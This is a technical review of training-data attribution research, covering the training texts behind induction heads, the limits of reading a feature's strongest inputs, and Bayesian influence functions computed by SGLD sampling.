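If 10% of tokens are such returns, B must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are, it must follow about 89% of the time. How reliably B follows matters more than the number of repeated pairs. When 10% of tokens are returns and B follows 90% of the time, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. Swapping the two percentages gives the same 9%, but no induction heads form. A model gains little by looking back for the last continuation if that continuation is usually wrong.

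Repetition alone was not enough either. When the underlying text chose each word independently of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even when both quantities were 0.9, although other measures showed partial copying. Near the boundary, heads formed only if the text also had word categories and a skewed distribution of word frequencies, as natural language does.

The same study predicts when induction heads emerge. For a batch of $B$ sequences, each $C$ tokens long, the number of training steps before emergence is about

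$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the numbers of training tokens this implies had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed numbers. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps needed by about 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%.

Longer contexts also led to emergence in fewer training steps, but they delayed it on the minimal task studied by Muşat and colleagues. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context in natural text contains more repetitions and gives the model more tokens per step, whereas a longer context in a retrieval task mainly makes the task harder.

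For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula gives about 390 steps. That fits the 160-million-parameter model, in which the heads formed before step 800, but in the 14-million-parameter model the sharp rise began only around step 1,200. This model is smaller than any that Aoyama and colleagues used, so size may affect when the heads form in models below their range.

### Are the top texts necessary?

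Deleting the top texts hinders the head's development, so Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary. But two of their results show that the texts are not strictly necessary. In most cases, the altered runs eventually reached similar final scores. The induction head also still grew stronger when they blocked the gradients of a random 95% of texts while it was forming.

The formula for emergence makes the second result less surprising. Blocking 95% of texts is roughly like shrinking the batch size $B$ to a twentieth. The number of steps to emergence varies with $B^{-0.37}$, so it should only triple. Blocking a random 10% should increase it by just 4%, which would explain why the random deletions had so little effect. The comparison is rough because the formula describes whole runs with a constant batch size.

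So no particular text is necessary, and the top texts mainly affect how fast the head forms. Repetition may still be necessary, though. Random deletion leaves the proportion of repetitive text unchanged, so the model learns the same thing from the remaining 5% of texts. Testing whether the head can form without repetition requires changing that proportion.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters. They excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that completed a token pair already seen in the same context. At step 5,000, the model could continue a repeated random string 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training,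 compared with only one in the altered model.

Removing the copying signal therefore does far more damage than removing a larger amount of data at random. Induction heads depend on a property spread across the whole corpus, and ranking texts can identify concentrated sources of it without identifying any that are indispensable. A lawyer or auditor therefore could not trace the head to a single document that "caused" it.

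### Synthetic data and larger models

If the structure of the top texts matters more than their content, artificial texts with the same structure should also help the heads form. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 top texts for the 14-million-parameter model and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their patterns as templates, which gave about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a small program for each pattern to generate new texts, and the researchers added these texts to the training data around the time the heads form.

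| Model | Texts added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are about 0.05 in every model. Patterns from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than its own patterns, which gave only 0.521. This is useful because tracing a head took 12 GPU-hours in the smallest model and 47 in the largest. However, the scores come from the end of the formation period, so they show an early advantage that may not last.

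Synthetic texts worked better than the real top texts in amounts up to 50,000, but at 100,000 the real texts worked better. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limited number of templates, which means that each additional synthetic text adds less that is new. The real texts are noisier but more varied.

Chen and colleagues also applied the ranking to two newer OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top texts include alphabetical word lists, tables that pair months with numbers, numbered episode titles and web-page code. Few of these texts contain exact repetition, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn copying from more abstract kinds of repetition. Differences between the OLMo-2 and Pythia training data could also explain the change in top texts. They did not retrain models at this scale, so it is unknown whether these texts affect the heads.

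### Influence through earlier heads

A head's behaviour depends on what it receives from earlier layers, and the ranking leaves this out. If $\theta_{\text{up}}$ stands for the parameters of the earlier layers, the full effect of giving a text extra weight is

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top \frac{d\theta_h}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_{\theta_{\text{up}}} f^\top \frac{d\theta_{\text{up}}}{d\varepsilon}.$$

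Mechanistic Data Attribution estimates only the first term. If the model learns to record previous tokens from a text, that text could be vital to the induction head and still get a low score for it, because training on the text changes a different head.

An experiment by Şahin and colleagues shows that the second term can matter. They took a model with random parameters and replaced the output of one early layer with the output of the same layer from a partly trained model, which already contained previous-token heads. This change alone slightly raised the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads, from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads' own parameters were still random.

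Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a local approximation and doesn't fully capture how influence travels through the network. The earlier comparison between heads shows that the texts they found are specific to induction heads, but it can't reveal texts they missed. One could look for missed texts by including the previous-token head's parameters in the calculation and seeing which texts rise in the ranking.

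### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

Induction heads interest researchers largely because Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. Chen and colleagues say their experiments provide direct causal evidence for this hypothesis. They measured in-context learning much as Olsson and colleagues did, by comparing the loss early and late in Wikipedia passages. Deleting the top texts worsened both the induction scores and this measure, and duplicating them improved both.

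But Chen and colleagues intervened on the data, not on the head. A file full of repeated tags trains the induction head, but it also trains every other part of the model that uses earlier text. The two measures could therefore rise and fall together even if neither caused the other. The random controls only rule out an effect of the amount of data, and Chen and colleagues concede that they can't exclude such confounders. A better test would make the same changes to the data while preventing the induction heads from learning. If in-context learning still changed, some of the effect must not depend on those heads.

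The measure is also a problem because nearly a third of the tokens in Pythia's training corpus complete a pair that has already occurred in the context. A model that learns to copy will therefore improve at late positions even if it learns nothing else from context. When Şahin and colleagues restricted a similar measure to tokens that a model can't predict by copying, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the model trained without the copying signal.

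They also tested both models on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the altered one. In some tasks, a model can copy the right answer from the examples. With those examples excluded, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. This is the best evidence that some in-context learning develops without the usual burst of induction heads. However, accuracy was low overall, the main comparison used one random seed, and the altered model still had a few weak induction heads.

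Adding repeated strings to the training data doesn't reliably improve in-context learning either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short strings of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger induction heads and did better on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list. The added strings also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps partly because they replaced natural text in a fixed training budget.

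Removing the heads from a trained model tests their role more directly. When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of the largest natural-text model, its score on the simple tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. So the finished model uses induction heads for some in-context tasks. For the model trained with extra copying practice, the drop was 14.5%. These figures are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%.

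The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis, namely that repetitive data builds induction heads and that these heads do much of the copying from context. For tasks that need more than copying, other heads may be more important. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) find that function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate, matter more for performance than induction heads. They also find signs that some function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so copying might still help function-vector heads develop. Yet function-vector heads also developed in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without the copying signal, which suggests that a strong copying stage isn't required.

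## Do a feature's strongest inputs show which examples created it?

Researchers knew what induction heads do before they looked for the training data behind them. With a feature from a sparse autoencoder, they usually have to work out its function first, and the standard way is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly. Even if those inputs are all song titles, song titles in the training data may not have created the feature. Which inputs activate a feature most, which part of an input causes the activation, and which training examples caused the feature to exist are separate questions, and their answers can differ even in a tiny example.

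### A feature made from two class means

A simple way to get a feature direction is to average the activations of inputs that have some property (the positives), average those of inputs that lack it (the negatives), and subtract:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

An input's activation on the feature is its dot product with $v$. Suppose each input has only two numbers and all the positives are at (2, 2). The table compares two possible sets of negatives.

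| Negatives at | Direction $v$ | Activation of positives | Activation of negatives | Activation of a new input at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the positives are the strongest inputs in the data, with an activation of 4. A researcher who read only those would see the same list twice and might give both features the same name. But the new input shows that one feature responds only to the second number and the other only to the first. The negatives cause this difference, although their activation is 0 and they rank last.

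The same positive input also activates the two features for different reasons. When $v = (0, 2)$, the feature's activation is $2 \times 0 + 2 \times 2$, which comes entirely from the input's second number. When $v = (2, 0)$, it comes entirely from the first.

Activation is also a poor guide to the effect of deleting a single example. Deleting an example $x$ from a class of $n$ moves the class mean $\mu$ by $(\mu - x)/(n-1)$, so the effect depends on how far $x$ is from that mean. If ten positives have mean (2, 2) and $v = (0, 2)$, deleting one at (2, 2) changes nothing, while deleting one at (5, 2) changes the direction to about (−0.33, 2), even though both have an activation of 4. If all the negatives are at exactly (2, 0), deleting any one of them has no effect, even though together they determine the feature.

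Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, found a similar pattern in real data. They studied an image model fine-tuned to recognize individual gorillas, and fitted a linear classifier to its activations to find a direction that separates males from females. Silverbacks (fully mature males) were mostly at one end of this direction and adult females at the other, with blackbacks (maturing males that can look like females) in between. But blackbacks were four times as common among the images that contributed most to the direction as in the training set overall. This kind of classifier depends mainly on examples near its boundary, so typical silverbacks contributed relatively little, even though they would top a list of strongest inputs.

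Even so, no single animal was essential. The classifier scored a random male above a random female up to 91% of the time, and removing all images of one gorilla and refitting changed this by at most 1.6 percentage points, sometimes for the better. But Nolting and colleagues refitted only the classifier, not the image model. The image model had separated the sexes about as well before it was fine-tuned on gorillas, so these photographs explain the direction the classifier found, but not why the model represents sex at all.

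Attribution for ordinary predictions also finds examples from other classes. For a photograph of a rhinoceros, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) identified images of similar-looking elephants and zebras as the training examples that counted most against the label "rhinoceros".

### Strongest inputs depend on the dataset searched

A feature's strongest inputs also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several text collections for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone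 taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. Researchers who each saw only one of these lists could confidently describe the neuron in different ways.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also read the top sentences for random directions in the activation space, though there is no reason to expect such directions to mean anything. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. So a coherent list of strongest inputs is weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular.

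Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble each other anyway. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, though. For 1.6% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance.

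Limiting the search to training data would not remove the problem. Google trained BERT on both Wikipedia and the same collection of novels, but the strongest inputs for neuron 221 suggested a different meaning in each. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions with a single meaning, which should help, but the strongest inputs for those directions still depend on which text a researcher searches.

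### What in the input causes the activation?

Even in the right inputs, the part where a feature is active may not be the part that activates it. Attention moves information between positions, so a feature can be strongest on one part of an image because of something in another part. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in CLIP, which processes an image as a grid of small patches. They traced a feature's activation backwards through the network and divided it among the input patches.

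One feature, called "Despair", was strongest on a patch of bare floor, but the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but also required eyes and a nose, so it was described as a "roaring face".

Han and colleagues tested the traces by starting with a blank image and adding patches from the original one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked the patches by the trace than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active. This is direct causal evidence, although a mostly blank image is unlike anything the model normally processes. Mismatches between the two kinds of map were rare in the first eight layers and most common in layer 22, where about 14% of the 100 features they checked by eye had one.

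Tracing can also reveal a misleading cue. When Nolting and colleagues traced their classifier's decisions to parts of the image, the infant often had high relevance in photographs of nursing females. An infant is good evidence that an adult gorilla is female, but it gives no information about the adult's appearance.

None of this identifies the training examples that created the feature. If a feature needs both pills and a frown to activate, a researcher knows what kind of image to look for in the training set, but the feature may have formed from different images and only later come to respond to these.

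### Ranking training examples by their influence on a feature

Influence functions address a feature's origin more directly, and the query can be the feature's average activation on a set of test inputs. Ranking each training example $z$ by its activation, $v \cdot a(z)$, where $a(z)$ is the model's activation vector on $z$, ignores the loss. If the model already predicts $z$ almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss on $z$ is close to zero, so more training on $z$ will change little, however strongly $z$ activates the feature. For the same reason, an example that helped form the feature early in training may get a low influence score at the end, because the model has since learned it.

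Chen and colleagues developed an attribution method for attention heads that can also target other components, and they tried it on two sparse autoencoder features in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. For one feature, the most influential texts were full of LaTeX formulas. For the other, they contained many line breaks, as in lists of short arithmetic questions with answers. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary and qualitative, and they retrained models only to test attention heads. The examples also don't show whether the most influential texts differ from a feature's strongest inputs, because a LaTeX feature's strongest inputs would be expected to include texts full of LaTeX too.

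One way to test this is to rank the same training data by how strongly each example activates the feature and by its estimated influence on the feature's formation, remove the top examples from each ranking, and retrain the model to see whether the feature still forms. No published study appears to have done this for a sparse autoencoder feature, but three come close.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues did retrain in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), but they studied directions found by linear classifiers. They trained image models on a tenth of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and used TRAK to rank the training images by their importance for detecting snakes from a middle layer. Removing the top 10,000 images and retraining made no difference to how well a classifier could detect snakes from that layer, even though 10,000 is a large number compared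 with the roughly 2,200 snake photographs in the training set.

Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept's origins are spread over many examples. That agrees with the results for induction heads, but their test may be too lenient. They trained the new classifiers on the same labelled snake photographs as before, so the classifiers might find a usable snake direction among general features for scales and curves, even in a network that had seen few snakes. Their other concept, a boundary between finely and coarsely textured regions, had only 20 validation images, too few to detect a small change.

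*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the rankings themselves. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction or by their activation along it, and retrained on filtered data. Influence on the direction best predicted which examples made the model's replies more evil. Faster methods, including plain activation, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. For 1,000 examples, plain activation took 57 seconds and influence on the direction took 1,170 seconds. This is evidence that the rankings differ in practice and that activation is still useful for filtering. However, Kowal and colleagues already had the direction before fine-tuning began, and they measured the model's replies, not the direction. Their results therefore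 concern what strengthens a trait and don't establish what created the direction.

The third study ranks features instead of training examples. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training example's influence on a prediction among the features of a sparse autoencoder. On questions about images, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of one model's answers, while removing the 256 most active changed only 8.3%. Strong activation is evidently a poor guide to a feature's effect on the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues also treat that effect as separate from what activates the feature.

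The method could not find examples like the negatives in the table, though. It computes the share of feature $j$ in the influence of training example $i$ as

$$A_{ij} = -\sum_t r_{itj}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial r_{itj}},$$

where $r_{itj}$ is the feature's activation at position $t$ of the example and $P_i$ is the example's influence with its sign reversed. If the feature is inactive throughout the example, every term is zero. That is reasonable for the purpose of Yao and colleagues, who want to know which existing features carry an example's influence. It would be a mistake to read the same scores as an account of where the features came from.

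### The autoencoder's own data and random seed

Researchers also train the sparse autoencoder separately from the model, so its own training text and random starting point can each affect which features it finds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If such a feature disappears when the seed changes, it makes little sense to ask which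 of the model's training examples created it in exactly that form.

But the disagreement between seeds may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words. Removing them hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower activity.

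Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace (a set of directions closed under addition and scaling) in every run. Similarly, positions on a map can be measured along north and east or along two other axes without changing the map. An influence query that measured activity in the whole subspace would not depend on one seed's choice of axes. For the stable features, the results of Gerasimov and colleagues make it more plausible that the model contains something whose training origins one could trace.

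The autoencoder's training text also affects which features it learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. At both sizes, the autoencoders already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so an autoencoder can represent activations well without learning the same features. Training on unusually varied activations instead of random ones made features easier to describe in words but worsened reconstruction.

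The text doesn't have to come from the model's training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia on FineWeb, a different collection of web pages from the one Pythia was trained on. Documents that Pythia never saw in training could therefore have partly shaped a feature found this way. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who obtained plausible descriptions of features from transformers with random parameters, which had no training data.

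A retraining test for features would have to allow for all of this. An experimenter could train one model on the full data and another without the most influential examples, then train several autoencoders on each model, using different seeds but the same text, and count how often the feature reappears. Directions in two separately trained models may not correspond, so it would be safer to match features by the inputs that activate them. The experimenter could also train models without the strongest-activating examples, and others without an equal number of random ones, to see whether influence or activation strength is the better guide to a feature's origins.

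## How does sampling nearby networks measure influence?

Most of the influence scores described so far depend on an approximate inverse of the Hessian. For a neural network, the exact inverse usually doesn't exist because many parameter settings compute the same function. A Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse by sampling many networks with parameters close to the trained ones and measuring whether their losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together.

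### When the Hessian has no inverse

The two-parameter network $abx$ shows the problem. If the correct output for the input 1 is 1, then $a = b = 1$ fits perfectly, and so does every other pair with $ab = 1$. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the Hessian at $a = b = 1$ is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its curvature is 2 in the direction that raises both parameters equally, and 0 in the direction that raises $a$ while lowering $b$. Inverting $H$ would mean dividing by that 0. Damping makes the division possible, but the damping constant alone determines the answer in a flat direction, so halving the constant doubles the estimated effect of any example whose gradient points in that direction.

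Statisticians call a model singular if different parameters can give the same predictions, or if some direction has no curvature. Neural networks are singular in both ways. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such models by the volume of good parameter settings instead of by curvature. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $t$. As $t$ shrinks, the volume follows a power law (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor):

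$$V(t) \propto t^{\lambda}.$$

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient and proposed it as a measure of a trained network's complexity. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the permitted error is halved. Some simple losses give these values:

| Loss near the minimum | Settings with loss below $t$ | $\lambda$ |
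|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | an interval of width $2t^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $x^2 + y^2$ | a disc of area $\pi t$ | 1 |
| $(x+y)^2$ | a strip with area proportional to $t^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $x^4$ | an interval of width $2t^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

A non-singular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. The network $abx$ has two parameters, but only their product $ab$ matters. It behaves like $(x+y)^2$, so its $\lambda$ is 1/2, the same as a non-singular model with one parameter.

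The loss $x^4$ is lowest only at $x = 0$, but its second derivative there is 0, just as it would be if the loss were constant. So the Hessian can't distinguish a direction that has no effect on the loss from one that has a noticeable effect only for larger movements.

### From a derivative to a covariance

The Bayesian approach replaces the single trained network with a posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings that favours those with low loss. Give one example $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\pi(\theta)$ be the prior, the distribution before any data:

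$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \propto q_\varepsilon(\theta) = \pi(\theta)\exp\Big(-\sum_k \ell(z_k;\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\Big).$$

The losses are added here and not averaged, so deleting $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1$. The average value of the query $f$ under this distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f] = \frac{\int f(\theta)\,q_\varepsilon(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int q_\varepsilon(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

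Differentiating $q_\varepsilon$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by $-\ell(z;\theta)$. The quotient rule then gives, at $\varepsilon = 0$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f]}{d\varepsilon} = -\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell(z)] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] = -\text{Cov}\big(f, \ell(z)\big).$$

This is the Bayesian influence function. If the query is a loss that tends to be low wherever the loss on $z$ is low, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so $z$ is helpful. Giving $z$ more weight makes settings with low loss on $z$ more probable, and the query loss tends to be low at those settings too.

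The derivation needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. Statisticians had already used the identity to study Bayesian models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to single checkpoints of large networks.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

The full posterior of a large network covers far too many settings to sample, and most of them have little to do with the model a researcher wants to study. Kreer and colleagues therefore use the local posterior that Lau and colleagues had introduced for estimating $\lambda$:

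$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss and $\theta^*$ is the checkpoint. The product $n\beta$ sets how strongly the data count, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution pulls towards the checkpoint. The usual way to draw from it is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step:

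1. Start at the checkpoint, with $\theta = \theta^*$.
2. Record the query and the loss on every training example to be scored.
3. Draw a random batch of training data and compute its average gradient $\bar g$.
4. Update the parameters, where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise $\xi$ has variance $\eta$ for each parameter:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\big(n\beta\,\bar g + \gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\big) + \xi.$$
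5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times, and discard the earliest records if the chain needs time to settle.
6. Run several such chains from the same checkpoint.
7. Compute the covariance between each example's recorded losses and the query's recorded values, and reverse its sign.

The method computes gradients only for the random batches in step 3 and uses just the losses of the scored examples, so it works for any differentiable network, including its attention and normalization layers. Kreer and colleagues often report correlations instead of covariances so that examples with volatile losses don't dominate the ranking.

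The same draws give an estimate of the local learning coefficient. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in training loss above its value at the checkpoint.

### A worked case with one parameter

Suppose there is one parameter, at distance $x$ from the checkpoint, and the losses on a training example $i$ and a query $j$ have gradients $g$ and curvatures $h$:

$$\ell_i = c_i + g_i x + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i x^2, \qquad \ell_j = c_j + g_j x + \tfrac{1}{2}h_j x^2.$$

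If the average training loss has its minimum at the checkpoint and curvature $H$ there, the local posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2 = 1/(n\beta H + \gamma)$. The covariance between $x$ and $x^2$ is zero by symmetry, and the variance of $x^2$ is $2s^4$, so

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = g_i g_j s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i h_j s^4.$$

The first term is the negative of the classical influence function with damping $\gamma$, and the second term has no counterpart in the classical formula.

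The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows what the second term adds. With $\beta = 1$ and no pull, the five curvatures add up to 5 and $s^2 = 0.2$. When the query is the parameter itself, the second term vanishes and the predicted effect of deleting the 10 is $-6 \times 0.2 = -1.2$, the same as the classical answer. When the query is the loss on the example 4, the classical formula predicts no effect, because 4 is also the mean and the loss has zero gradient there. The Bayesian covariance is $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$, so deleting the 10 should raise the expected loss by 0.02. The loss rises because four numbers determine the mean less precisely than five, and a wider posterior has a higher expected loss.

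But the true rise is 1.15. Widening accounts for only 0.025 of it, and the rest comes from the mean moving to 2.5. The Bayesian formula depends on more of the loss's shape, but it shares the classical formula's error for whole deletions.

As the dataset grows, $s^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. The second term therefore matters most for small datasets, and in flat directions, where only $\gamma$ limits the variance.

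The difference is larger for a quartic loss. Let the total loss on 10,000 examples be $10{,}000\,x^4$, with $\gamma = 1$. The Hessian at the minimum is zero, so the damped classical formula multiplies $g_i g_j$ by $1/\gamma = 1$. But the quartic term keeps $x$ close to zero, so the posterior variance is only about 0.0034. The damped formula therefore overestimates the Bayesian influence by a factor of about 300.

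Neither figure shows how far the exact minimum moves. If the deleted example had a gradient of 1, the posterior mean moves by about 0.003, while the minimum moves by 0.029. A network trained until it reached the minimum of its loss would shift by the larger amount, so even a perfect calculation of Bayesian influence can get the size of the effect wrong.

### Tests on image and language models

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, by retraining it 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Across five repetitions, the Bayesian scores predicted the retrained losses about as well as EK-FAC did, slightly better when the set of scored images was small and slightly worse when it was large. Both methods consistently did better than TRAK and the plain product of gradients, although TRAK normally averages over several models and used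 only one here.

The linear datamodeling scores varied a lot between the five repetitions, with all the methods' scores rising and falling together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the score is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture the effects of data. By their formula, they rank the 10,000 test images by loss within each retrained model, whereas the usual score ranks the retrained models for each query. A method could therefore score higher by predicting which images are hard for every model, even if it can't predict the effects of changing the training data.

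The results for language models were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on random halves of a set of Wikipedia text and measured how well each method predicted the losses:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

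The Bayesian figure is the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better settings to close it. Random error may also contribute. With the 1,200 draws they used, an estimated correlation would have an error of about 0.03 even if all the draws were independent, which is enough to hide weak influences.

The Bayesian method can measure influence between single tokens. The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, so the same forward passes give a score for every pair. In Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, strongly correlated pairs included "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". This model was not retrained, so the pairs show that the losses on related words vary together, but not that training on one word would improve predictions of the other. Results for whole passages were poor. When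 the query was an assistant's description of its objective, neither EK-FAC nor the Bayesian method ranked recognizably relevant passages first among the 400 scored.

The two methods can also disagree about whether an example helps. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different scales, since oranges could help a model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If so, the settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ partly determine which kind of influence the Bayesian method measures.

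### Speed

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the small image classifier, but on the largest Pythia models the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time estimating the curvature from a million texts, a step needed only once per model. The stored result takes 41 GiB for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and can be reused for any number of later queries.

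The comparison involved only 400 training texts and 18 queries. With 2,000 draws, the Bayesian method needs 2,000 forward passes per text. Ranking a million texts, as Chen and colleagues did to trace an induction head, would therefore take 2 billion forward passes. EK-FAC would need about a million gradients for a single query once it has estimated the curvature. So the Bayesian method's speed helps mainly when a researcher has a short list of candidate texts or wants scores for single tokens.

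### Does the sampler reach the local posterior?

The mathematical guarantees for SGLD don't cover networks of this kind. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum, and that singular models can exceed it. For example, with the quartic loss $nx^4$, one step without the noise and the pull multiplies $x$ by $1 - 2\eta n x^2$. If a random draw ever takes $x$ more than $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$ from the minimum at 0, every later step takes it further away.

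Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together and whose learning coefficients are known exactly. The networks had up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes that suited it. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range. It also produced obvious numerical errors when the step size was too large. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return wrong estimates that looked plausible.

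This is encouraging evidence that samplers can measure the local shape of a loss. But the learning coefficient depends only on the average loss, while influence depends on the covariance between particular examples, which a sampler could estimate incorrectly even if it gets the average right.

How many steps a chain needs depends on the step size $\eta$ and the strength $\gamma$ of the pull toward the checkpoint. In a perfectly flat direction, only this pull brings the parameters back, and each step of plain SGLD closes a fraction $\eta\gamma/2$ of the distance to the checkpoint. In the speed comparison, $\eta$ was 0.000005 and $\gamma$ was 300, so a plain SGLD chain would need about 1,300 steps to remove most of the effect of its starting point, but each chain ran for 500. The chains may still have been long enough, because RMSProp scaling changes the step sizes, but some of the reported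 speed may come from using chains too short to give accurate results.

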